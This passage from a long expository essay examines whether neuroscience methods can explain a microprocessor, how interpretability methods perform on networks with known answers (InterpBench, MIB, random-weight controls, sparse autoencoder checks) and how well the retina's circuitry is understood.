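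For the lesions, Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which left it permanently switched on. They then started each game and checked whether the chip got as far as drawing the first frame. Lesions to 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and lesions to 1,560 stopped all three. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. (These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly off.)

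These transistors can't be specialized for *Donkey Kong*, because the designers finished the chip six years before the game appeared. A researcher who got the same result from an animal, though, might well infer that kind of specialization. The transistors carry out small general operations, such as one step of an addition. Suppose that a certain transistor, when stuck on, spoils only additions that carry a digit out of the third column. If the opening instructions of *Donkey Kong* include such an addition and those of the other games don't, the lesion will stop only *Donkey Kong*. A payroll program that included such an addition would need the same transistor just as much.

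The label therefore depends on which games the experimenters tried. With a fourth game, probably some of the 186 transistors would stop being specific to one game, and some of the 1,565 that seemed to have no effect would turn out to be necessary. "No effect" means only that the game's first frame still appeared without the transistor. Jonas and Kording accept that lesions could have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation, but they add that neuroscientists can almost never get a brain to do only one thing.

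### Recording the activity

To compute tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike. They plotted each transistor's recent switching rate against the brightness of the pixel the game had just displayed. A small number of transistors had strong tuning, and some of the curves had a single clean peak, like the curve of a visual cortex cell that responds most to one angle. None of the five transistors they present has a direct role in setting brightness. Their activity and the brightness of the screen probably both change as the game moves from one stage to the next, which would be enough to produce the curves.

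Next they looked at correlations among 64 transistors during the start of *Space Invaders*, recording the "spike words", meaning which transistors switched together at each moment. Most pairs showed almost no correlation, which suggested that the transistors acted independently. But when the researchers shuffled the data to imitate independent transistors, the number switching together differed greatly from the real data. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong correlations across groups in real neurons, and often hope that it will reveal how neurons interact. The chip produces these statistics too, though its interactions are very simple. A pattern shared by such different systems isn't much help in working out how either of them works.

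Neuroscientists also study the averaged activity of many cells, which an electrode picks up from the surrounding tissue. Jonas and Kording imitated this by averaging the switching within five regions of the chip. The averages looked a lot like brain signals. Each region had its own rhythms, and their strength fell with frequency in roughly the way that some neuroscientists take as a sign that a brain is poised between order and disorder. Jonas and Kording had expected sharper peaks at a few frequencies. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the instructions being run, so modeling the regions as coupled oscillators would be a poor way to learn about the chip's registers.

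They used the same averages to look for influence between regions, with a method called Granger causality. It compares two predictions of a region's activity Y, one from the past of Y alone and one that also uses the past of another region, X. A common measure is

G = ln(E1 / E2)

where E1 is the average squared error of the first prediction and E2 that of the second. If the past of X helps, E2 is smaller than E1 and G is above zero. The version used on the chip also took the other regions' pasts into account.

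Some of the results correctly showed that the decoder, which interprets instructions, affects the bits that record the chip's status, and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But the analysis of *Donkey Kong* also showed communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and the analysis of *Pitfall* missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. One region can help predict another without affecting it, for instance when the same signal reaches the first region slightly earlier. Even a perfect map of influences among five regions would leave out everything that happens inside them.

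The last analysis, dimensionality reduction, used all 3,510 transistors at once. The researchers arranged the activity in a table, with a row for each transistor and a column for each time step, and approximated it as the product of two smaller tables, W and H, with no negative numbers. Each column of W lists how strongly each transistor takes part in one component, and the matching row of H gives that component's strength over time. The researchers chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable results, then compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Two components followed the two phases of the clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

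This was arguably the study's best result, since the clock and the read-write signal do matter, but it does not come close to showing how the chip adds two numbers. The comparison also depended on a list of 25 meaningful signals, which somebody studying an unknown system would not have. Jonas and Kording note that the method allows only linear combinations, while transistors are non-linear, and that it describes a system with several levels as a flat set of components.

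### Whether the test was fair

When Jonas presented the work at a 2015 workshop, some in the audience said they had thought of doing the same thing years earlier, and others said it attacked a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports both reactions and the objections of Terrence Sejnowski, one of the two researchers behind the shape-from-shading network, who called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A small team designed the chip to exact specifications, whereas evolution shaped the brain over millions of years. The brain's responses vary from one occasion to the next, other circuits can take over when one fails, and learning keeps changing the connections. Sejnowski also said that in the brain "the software is the hardware", whereas one chip can run different programs.

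Jonas and Kording agree that people should be careful about generalising from chips to brains, but they argue that most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. The chip is small and free of noise, it has one kind of transistor where a brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron, and experimenters can do anything they like to it. This argument seems right for randomness and redundancy. If a second circuit takes over after a lesion, the experimenter sees no effect and may wrongly conclude that the damaged part did nothing.

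The comparison between the chip and a brain is less convincing when it comes to their origins. Evolution and learning both favour changes that improve behaviour, so they may tie particular parts of a brain to particular behaviours more closely than the chip's designers tied transistors to games. As evidence, SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) points out that damage to one region of a brain very often causes a specific loss, which isn't what happened on the chip. Jonas and Kording would answer that knowing where a function is located is only the first step towards understanding it. That is true, but a method that reliably locates functions in brains has still done better there than it did on the 6502.

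The same essay also criticises the lesion experiment for mixing up two levels, since it damaged hardware and then tested software. This is like damaging a person's brain and testing only whether that person can still play *Donkey Kong*. A fairer experiment would have tested the chip's general instructions, such as adding, comparing, and storing a number, instead of games. Jonas and Kording partly accept this when they write that controlling the exact code would make lesions far more meaningful. But they don't accept that neuroscientists are in a better position, since nobody has a list of the brain's basic instructions to test one by one.

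Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that a damaged chip tends either to run or to crash, while damage to a brain more often changes behaviour by degrees. Measuring how vigorously a fish swims after a lesion is more informative than checking whether a game starts. But the chip seemed brittle partly because Jonas and Kording recorded only whether the first frame appeared, when they could have compared the pictures or counted wrong calculations.

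Another criticism is that the study used the methods naively. Neuroscientists usually form a hypothesis, test it, and design the next experiment around the result, rather than applying seven analyses to a single set of recordings and stopping there. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure to understand a chip doesn't mean that a whole field would fail to understand the brain after decades of developing specialised tools and theories. He still agreed with the study's main point, and compared gathering data without theory to the work of astronomers who catalogued the planets' motions before Newton explained them.

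Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they were checking the naive use of these methods, but they defend this by saying that graduate courses teach the methods and researchers commonly use them this way. They also agree that theory would have helped most, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. But they doubt that guessing and testing will be enough for the brain, because there are so many possible models that people will find the right one only if the brain is fairly simple. They conclude by blaming neuroscientists' current approaches, and leave open that neuroscientists with better ones could understand the chip.

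Despite the objections, the study is good evidence that these analyses, applied to passive recordings and crude lesions without a theory, can give tidy results that explain almost nothing. It is weak evidence about what neuroscientists could achieve on the same chip with ten years and a free choice of experiments, because nobody has tried. The study also didn't measure understanding; two people who already knew how the chip works judged that the results fell short of it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) took the study as a reason to replace such judgements with a formal definition of success.

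### Later attempts

Benster describes how a patient experimenter might have recovered the chip's hierarchy without the designers' notes. The experimenter would vary the voltages on a single transistor until its behaviour was clear, then do the same with small groups of transistors until they could be recognised as gates, and then with larger circuits such as an adder. The wiring list would then show how the pieces fit together. The hard part would be choosing which transistors to group at each step, and Benster thinks this would be much harder in a brain, which may have no such hierarchy.

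Wang and Kording (2022) used the same simulated chip in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* to study a narrower question, which transistors affect which others. They set aside transistors whose activity duplicated another's, disturbed each of the rest in the middle of a short stretch of the recording, and noted which others changed within half a tick of the clock. They repeated this for 320 stretches. Effects were rare (about 300 of 36,000 pairs in the first stretch) and depended on timing. One transistor with a link to the clock affected a large part of the chip at one moment but very little at two earlier ones. Another, despite its connections, affected no other transistor at the moment of the test.

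Using these results as the correct answers, they trained a network to recognise causal pairs from recordings of the undisturbed chip alone. The training data covered half of the transistors during *Donkey Kong*, and the test used the other half. They scored each method by average precision, which is 1 if the method ranks every causal pair above every non-causal pair. The trained network averaged 0.48 and Granger causality 0.13. On *Pitfall* and *Space Invaders*, which were not in its training data, the network scored 0.44 and 0.49. So, unlike the lesion results, what the network learned applied to the chip in general and not just to one game.

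This is real progress on a small part of the problem. A list of causal pairs doesn't identify an adder or explain how the chip uses one. The method also needs thousands of disturbances with known results to learn from, and these must come from a system of the same kind.

Security researchers study undocumented processors differently. Manufacturers keep many details of modern chips secret, so researchers infer them by running specially written programs and measuring what happens. *ProcReverser* (2026) describes a system of AI agents in five roles that turns a question about a processor's hidden properties into a program with controls, runs it on the real chip, and reports the evidence. The people who ask these questions already know how processors work in general. For example, they ask how a particular chip predicts which instruction will come next because they know that modern chips make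 such predictions. Jonas and Kording thought this kind of prior theory would have helped them most, and neuroscientists have much less of it.

### What carries over to trained networks

Researchers who study trained networks have the same complete access to their system that Jonas and Kording had to the microprocessor. That access did not produce an explanation of the chip. The objections to their study don't change this, because they concerned the choice of system and methods, not missing data. It would be a mistake to expect a language model's internals to become clear just because they are all visible.

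The false *Donkey Kong* transistor probably also has a counterpart in language models. A language model uses the same weights to translate, write code and answer questions, and the prompt determines which it does, somewhat as a program determines what a chip does. If ablating a neuron impairs only one of three test tasks, the neuron may be specialised for that task, or it may do something general that the other two tasks happened not to require. Testing many more tasks would help distinguish these possibilities, as would a hypothesis about what the neuron does that predicts which of the new tasks should fail.

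The analogy between a microprocessor and a trained network has limits. The designers of the 6502 did not know about *Donkey Kong*, whereas training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the text or images it is learning from, so specialised neurons are at least possible in a trained network. The choice of which parts to study also matters. A reader of the SelfAwarePatterns essay remarked that if a computer is simulating a network that recognises cats, the equivalent of a brain lesion is to delete one of the simulated neurons. Breaking one of the computer's transistors could disturb all of them. Interpretability researchers already work on the simulated neurons.

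In *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist uses this difference to explain why the methods failed on the chip. Engineers design each level of a computer so that people working on one can ignore the others. Someone improving a transistor doesn't need to think about video games, so there is little reason to expect a transistor's activity to match anything in a game. Brains and trained networks develop through many small changes, each of which has to keep the whole system working, and this may force their parts to track things in the outside world. As evidence, the essay cites the many interpretable units that researchers have found in networks, far more than anyone finds in a processor.

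The argument is plausible, and its author presents it as a guess. But the number of interpretable units is weaker evidence than it seems. Jonas and Kording also found transistors with neat tuning curves, and they could tell the curves were misleading only because they had the chip's design. Nobody has the equivalent for a large language model. The essay's better evidence is that researchers can predictably change a network's behaviour by changing its internal activity, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California. Jonas and Kording forced transistors on, but they never tried a comparable experiment, such as replacing one stored number with another and predicting what the game would do. So it isn't yet clear how much of the difference in success is due to the systems and how much to the experiments.

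Lazebnik's complaint about biologists' diagrams applies only partly to attribution graphs, whose arrows have calculated strengths that the biologists' arrows lacked. But researchers still name and group the features by hand, and they have no standard symbols to ensure that two teams reading the same graph infer the same mechanism.

Jonas and Kording noted that people were also struggling to reverse engineer artificial neural networks, another human-made system. In 2017 they considered the more complex networks completely opaque, and thought this a bad sign for neuroscience if brains learn in a similar way. Interpretability researchers have since explained pieces of much larger models. It is hard to tell from the large models alone how many of those explanations are misleading in the way the *Donkey Kong* result was. The natural place to find out is a small network whose algorithm is already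 known.

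## Interpretability methods tried on networks with known answers

Interpretability researchers can test their methods against a known answer in two ways. They can build a mechanism into a network and see whether a method finds it, or they can randomise a network's weights, so that it has learned nothing, and see whether the method still produces apparent findings. Both tests provide the kind of ground truth that Jonas and Kording had for the microprocessor, in systems much closer to the ones researchers want to understand.

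### Building the answer in

In *Tracr* (2023), Lindner, Kramár and colleagues describe a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. They compare interpretability research without networks whose workings are already known to designing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

Compiled networks can be too easy to read. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model on many pairs of programs and compiled weights. The model recovered the exact program for more than 30% of the test networks, and over 70% of the programs it wrote did the same thing as the originals. But nobody has such pairs to train on for ordinary networks, whose weights also look very different. Most weights in a compiled network are zero, and none of its features are in superposition.

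Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to make the test more realistic by training 86 small transformers to carry out known circuits. They first assigned each step of a program to a part of the network. During training they repeatedly copied a part's activity from a run on one input into a run on another, and penalised the network unless its output changed as the program's would. An earlier version of this training did not check the parts with no assigned step, and some of them ended up performing part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues therefore also penalised the network whenever copying activity into one of those parts changed the output.

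They used 16 of these networks to compare automatic methods for finding circuits. One method, ACDC, cuts connections one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output. It clearly beat a method that learns which parts to switch off, although earlier tests on circuits worked out by hand had not shown which was better. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change. Its basic form did poorly, but it did about as well as ACDC when it averaged the gradients over several points (integrated gradients).

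### Finding the circuit and matching the behaviour

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests interpretability methods on one network with a known circuit and four ordinary language models. One task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. For the network with the known circuit, each method's score is the chance that it ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing should score about 0.5.

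Nobody knows the true circuit in the ordinary models, so there they measured faithfulness, meaning how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m measures how strongly the output favours the right answer over the wrong one. A circuit with f = 1 favours the right answer as strongly as the whole model does. The distance score in the table averages the gap between f and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so a lower score is better.

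| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Activation patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over activities | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
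| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

A method can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other. Activation patching, which measures the exact effect of changing each connection, gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Information flow routes, which look for similar activity at the two ends of a connection without intervening, did fairly well on the known circuit but barely beat random scores on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that activation patching did poorly because it is slow, and so was run on fewer examples, and because it tests connections one at a time when their effects may combine. The known-circuit column comes from a single network, and since random scores reached 0.44 there, small differences in that column probably mean little.

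Later work has mostly pursued faithfulness. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which new methods matched or beat the old ones on the ordinary models. None of the new entries has a score for the known circuit, so 0.81 was still the best score on it in November 2025. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports a large gain over a rival method on twelve combinations of ordinary models and tasks. Summing one minus the distance score over all twelve gives 9.1 for the new method and 1.0 for the rival, out of a possible 12. The gain is progress in matching behaviour, but it can't show whether either method found the right parts.

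The best methods now make few mistakes on InterpBench's small networks. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counts the missing and false connections in circuits found in 16 of these networks. Attribution patching with integrated gradients missed an average of 1.65 true connections per network, about 75% of its errors, which implies roughly 2.2 errors in all. A new method, CircuitLasso, missed 1.90 and made about 2.3 errors in all. Missing connections are harder to notice than false ones, because a researcher can test each connection in a proposed circuit but has no list of those left out.

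Faithfulness is also an unreliable way to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size that the same method found for the same task. On InterpBench, the more faithful circuit did worse on new test inputs in 2.5% of comparisons for attribution patching with integrated gradients, and in 16.2% for a method that learns which connections to remove. For ACDC, the rate was 8.4% when the researchers ablated parts by substituting activity from another input, and 51.9%, about what chance would give, when they ablated parts by setting their activity to zero. Some of that higher rate may come from the benchmark itself, since Gupta and colleagues had already found that zeroing parts outside the built-in circuits disturbs the networks.

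All these tests measure whether a method can locate a circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that the benchmarks with known circuits had not tested whether anyone could explain what the parts do. It introduces such a test for AI agents, built on InterpBench, which checks their explanations against the original programs.

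### Sparse autoencoders with known features

InterpBench's networks have too few features to test a sparse autoencoder, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activity instead. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and formed each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They trained four autoencoder designs on this data, each with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. They counted a feature as recovered if the autoencoder learned a direction whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.8 (1 means the same direction).

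When all the features were equally common, a design called TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per data point, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (one found 3 of 3,200), although they explained about 67% of the variance.

In language, some features are far more common than others. Korznikov and colleagues imitated this with features whose frequencies ranged from about one data point in 16 to one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, because the common features account for most of the variance. A researcher who looked only at explained variance could not have told the designs apart. Earlier tests had better results, but they usually had only about twice as many features as dimensions, while this one had 32 times as many.

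The artificial features were independent and pointed in random directions. This may not be true of real features, so these percentages don't carry over directly to language models. But the experiment shows that a method can produce a good reconstruction while missing nearly all the features.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to respond to the photographs.

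The mistake was not correcting for multiple comparisons. A brain scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one separately. If an analyst tests 10,000 volumes and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, about 500 should appear active by chance. The remedy is to require stronger evidence for each volume when testing many. The fish study contributed to a wider reassessment of brain imaging, in which researchers also found that different teams could get different results from the same data.

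Méloux's team, whose XOR experiment found many explanations for one small network, also wrote *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis explains a system by a mechanism the system is known to lack, and it lists many examples from other researchers' work. Maps meant to show which pixels mattered to an image network can still look sensible after researchers randomise the network's weights. Circuit searches and tests that match an algorithm to a network have also produced explanations of random networks.

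Their own experiments used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activity. They probed every layer of BERT, an older language model, for whether a film review was positive or negative. All the layers did much better than guessing. But the team also probed 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from them. Their test calculates

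p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks and k is how many of them score at least as well as the trained one. With 100 random networks, p can't fall below about 0.01, and if five of them match the trained network it is 6/101, or about 0.06, just missing the usual 0.05 threshold.

Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did pass the test, but only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, because the words themselves carry a lot of it and much of that survives a pass through random layers. A probe can therefore correctly detect the information in a random network, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned to compute it.

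### Random networks and sparse autoencoders

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of control on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activity of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of copies with random weights. A separate language model then described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder and used each description to judge whether words marked in a text activated the feature.

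In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers fed the trained model random noise instead of words, the scores fell almost to chance, so the scoring procedure does not give high scores to everything. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smaller models, and other researchers had found a clear difference in one-layer transformers and in transformers trained on chess.

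Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract things. "Active on the word 'river'" is an accurate description and gets a high score, but an untrained network can have such a feature. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders find something of interest in trained models. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest there.

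Korznikov and colleagues tried the reverse, keeping the language model trained and making part of the autoencoder random. One version fixed the feature directions at random values, and another let each direction move only slightly from its random start. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single features match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing one fact in a model without disturbing others.

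The version with slight movement could still learn a good deal about real features. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but each can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The fully trained autoencoders learned more, yet they scored hardly any higher on the three tests. Mueller and colleagues found a related weakness in ordinary models, where autoencoder features were no better than single neurons for locating the variables of a proposed algorithm.

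### When several explanations fit

A random control can expose an explanation of a mechanism that isn't there, but it is less useful when several explanations fit a real mechanism equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could, in principle, determine it uniquely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small network in which the circuit is not identifiable. An input X is 0 or 1, two neurons A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is on. Deleting either neuron alone leaves the output unchanged, so the circuits "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" are all perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out "A and B" but doesn't decide between the other two.

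A different experiment distinguishes the circuits. When X is 0 and A is switched on, the network outputs 1, but the circuit "B alone" predicts 0, so it must be wrong. Switching B on instead rules out "A alone" in the same way. Only the circuit with both neurons predicts every result.

The XOR experiment by Méloux and colleagues showed how large this problem can be. They found 85 working circuits in a trained network, each with hundreds of interpretations on average. When they repeated the search on many small networks, none had exactly one interpretation. When they instead started from a list of algorithms and looked for places where each might run, they found a unique match in fewer than 2% of networks.

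The true totals are higher than these counts because the researchers left the least sparse circuits, which were too numerous to check, out of the repeated searches. But they also treat two explanations as incompatible even when the only difference is which neurons carry out the same algorithm, so thousands of explanations need not mean thousands of different algorithms.

Méloux's team now proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher would state which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The best explanation e has the smallest average error:

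L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

In the example with A and B, three explanations have zero error on the question "what is the output for each X?" Only one still has zero error after questions about switching each neuron on are added. Adding questions can never increase the number of perfect explanations. If several remain, the researcher should report all of them, along with the uncertainty and a comparison with random networks.

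The proposal makes hidden choices visible but doesn't specify which experiments will distinguish between the explanations of a large model. Backup pathways in such a model may operate only on some inputs, and the team accepts that finding the right interventions is an open problem. They also exempt exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. That seems sensible, since the discovery that Claude plans its rhymes began with an unexpected finding.

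### Whether built-in mechanisms resemble learned ones

The main objection to tests on built-in circuits is that training may not produce circuits like them. Gupta and colleagues found some evidence that theirs are realistic. The weights they examined were distributed similarly to those of an ordinarily trained network. When they ablated the parts ACDC had rejected, their networks also behaved more like ordinary ones than the compiled networks did.

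The researchers regard InterpBench as an easy test because each network is small and performs only one task. On this view, a method that fails there will not work on the largest language models. But the networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because the researchers trained each one until it matched its program perfectly. That could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly, and if so, those methods might do better on ordinary models.

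Success on InterpBench may not carry over to other networks either. Gupta and colleagues' training penalises any influence from outside the chosen circuit, which discourages the backup pathways that make circuits hard to identify in ordinary networks. A method could find every connection in InterpBench and still find only one of several pathways that are each sufficient for a language model's behaviour.

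Random controls avoid most of this objection because researchers can run them on the model they want to explain. Some, such as randomising a single block of layers, take little compute even on a large model. But a random network rarely has a competing mechanism that does the same job, so an explanation can pass this control and still be about the wrong mechanism.

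## How much of the retina is understood

The retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is probably the easiest part of the vertebrate nervous system to study. A piece of it keeps working for hours in a dish. Its input is an image, which experimenters can control exactly. Its output leaves along the optic nerve, and it receives almost no signals back from the brain. Researchers have been recording that output for more than seventy years.

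### Five classes and about 130 types

Retinal neurons fall into five classes. Photoreceptors turn light into electrical signals, rods in dim light and cones in brighter light. They pass these signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. The other two classes mostly carry signals sideways. Horizontal cells link neighbouring photoreceptors, and amacrine cells do the same among bipolar and ganglion cells. Many bipolar and ganglion cells are either ON cells, which respond when their patch of the image brightens, or OFF cells, which respond when it darkens.

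Each class contains types that differ in shape, wiring, gene activity and responses. Cells of one type usually sit at regular distances from each other, so together they cover the whole image. If researchers group cells by their responses and find that the cells are also regularly spaced, the group is probably a real type. Interpretability researchers have no equally simple way to check a list of features.

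*A standardized nomenclature for the rods and cones of the vertebrate retina* (Baden, Angueyra and colleagues, 2025) lists about 130 types of neuron in the mouse retina: three photoreceptors, one horizontal cell, 15 bipolar cells, about 63 amacrine cells and 45 ganglion cells. It describes this list as probably close to complete. A year earlier, *Comprehensive single-cell atlas of the mouse retina* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2024) combined measurements of gene activity from more than 330,000 cells. These included 147,700 bipolar cells, compared with 19,800 in the main earlier study, yet they still fell into the 15 known types, which is good evidence that the bipolar list is complete. But four amacrine types and two ganglion types each split in two, bringing the counts for those classes to 67 and 47, so these lists may still grow.

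Different methods took a long time to agree on how many types of ganglion cell the mouse retina has. *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* (2017) lists earlier estimates of about 12 types by shape, at least 16 by genetic markers and at least 30 by optical recordings of activity. Goetz, Jessen and colleagues (2022) then classified cells by responses, shape and gene activity together, and found 42 types that make up 89% of the population, which is close to the 45 or 47 types found from gene activity alone.

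Counts for primates are less settled. Kling, Brackbill and colleagues (2025) report in *Cell-type specific repertoire of responses to natural scenes* that anatomists have identified at least 20 types of primate ganglion cell. Kling and colleagues recorded 936 ganglion cells from macaques and could distinguish 12 types by their responses, but could match only seven of these across recordings. In *Connectome of a human foveal retina*, Kim, Packer and colleagues (2025) mapped a small piece of the fovea, the central area that gives the sharpest vision. They sorted its 599 ganglion cells into 11 provisional types, and nearly 90% were midget cells, which have very small receptive fields.

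### Filters and feature detectors

In 1953 Stephen Kuffler, working on cats, and Horace Barlow, working on frogs, separately showed that the centre of a ganglion cell's receptive field and the area around it have opposing effects. In the ON cells Kuffler described, light in the centre raises the firing rate and light in the surrounding area lowers it. Light that covers both has little effect, so the cell responds mainly to local differences in brightness.

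In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, including the McCulloch and Pitts who proposed the 1943 model neuron, got a different picture by showing frogs moving shapes. Some fibres in the frog's optic nerve responded best when a small dark object moved through the receptive field, and the team suggested these were bug detectors. Like the label "both inputs" for h2, the term "bug detector" describes what excites the cell, and any account it implies of what the rest of the brain does with the signal is only a guess.

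Many neuroscientists continued to treat the retina as a simple filter that adjusts and sharpens the image. In 2010 Tim Gollisch and Markus Meister argued in a review, *Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed*, that this view could not explain why the retina needs so many types of cell. They gathered evidence that the retina carries out various more specific tasks. Some ganglion cells respond when an object moves against its background but not when the whole image shifts, as it does whenever the eye moves. Others respond early to a steadily moving object, which partly makes up for the delay in processing.

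This list of tasks may partly reflect how researchers look for them. *Natural motion statistics unify direction computations* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to define a feature such as direction or colour, vary it, and check whether any neurons are tuned to it. Researchers have almost always found such neurons, just as Jonas and Kording found transistors tuned to the brightness of a pixel.

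### The linear-nonlinear model

The standard model of a ganglion cell fits in one line:

r = f(k·s)

Here s is a list of how far each pixel in the last few frames was above or below average brightness, and k gives a weight for each entry. The weighted sum is k·s, and the function f turns it into a firing rate r, which can't be negative. To estimate k, experimenters usually show the retina a randomly flickering checkerboard, known as white noise, and average the frames that came just before each spike. The model has the same form as an artificial neuron, so using it means treating everything between the image and the optic nerve as a single unit.

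The model works well for some artificial stimuli. In 2016 Heitman and colleagues tested a similar model, which also takes account of the cell's own recent spikes, on macaque parasol cells. These cells are a common type, with larger receptive fields and faster responses than midget cells. The similar model accurately reproduced their responses to white noise, but it failed on natural images that moved as they would with the animal's eye movements, even when the researchers had fitted it to natural images.

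A grating of light and dark bars shows one reason. Suppose that two pixels fill the receptive field and k = (1, 1). A light bar beside a dark one gives s = (1, −1), so k·s = 0. If the bars swap places, s = (−1, 1) and k·s is still 0, so the model predicts no response to either pattern. But many real cells respond at every swap. Adding a hidden layer, as for XOR, could account for this. If each pixel had its own bipolar cell that passed on only increases in brightness, the sum would be ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1 whichever way round the bars are.

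Models with such a layer need a lot of data, so Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, tried a simpler correction:

r = f(m + w·c)

In this version, m is the average brightness in the receptive field, c measures how much the brightness varies within it, and w sets how much that variation matters. The researchers tested both models on ganglion cells from marmosets, which are small monkeys. The table shows the new model's correlation with the real responses divided by the old model's, so 1.00 means no improvement.

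| Ganglion cells | White noise | Natural movie |
|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| OFF parasol | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| ON parasol | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| Large OFF (probably several types) | 1.41 | 1.32 |

How much the old model misses therefore depends on the type of cell. For OFF midget cells responding to a natural movie, the correction didn't help at all, possibly because natural scenes have little detail fine enough to vary within such small receptive fields. The old model could still be wrong about these cells in other ways. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (2026) reports, for example, that the centres of midget cells' receptive fields grew and their surrounds became stronger under natural stimuli, so the k that experimenters measure with white noise isn't quite the one that applies to natural scenes.

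Sridhar and colleagues also found that, under white noise, their model predicted best when they first blurred away detail finer than about 40–50 micrometres. This is about the spread of the branches with which a marmoset bipolar cell collects its input, as expected if bipolar cells are the hidden layer.

### A trained network as a model of the retina

The most accurate models in this line of work are themselves trained networks. Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, trained a three-layer network to predict how salamander ganglion cells respond to jittering photographs. Its predictions were much better than those of linear-nonlinear models. They came close to the limit set by the cells' own variability, which the researchers estimated from five to ten repeats of each test. (More repeats would raise that limit.)

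They then tested whether the inside of the network resembled the inside of the retina, using recordings of 43 bipolar and amacrine cells from other retinas. The network had never been trained on these recordings. For each cell, they found the best match among the network's 16 types of hidden unit. The matches were about as close as those between the most similar pairs of real cells. This is good evidence that the network developed something like the retina's intermediate signals, though choosing the best match for each cell tends to raise the scores, and most of the recorded cells were OFF cells.

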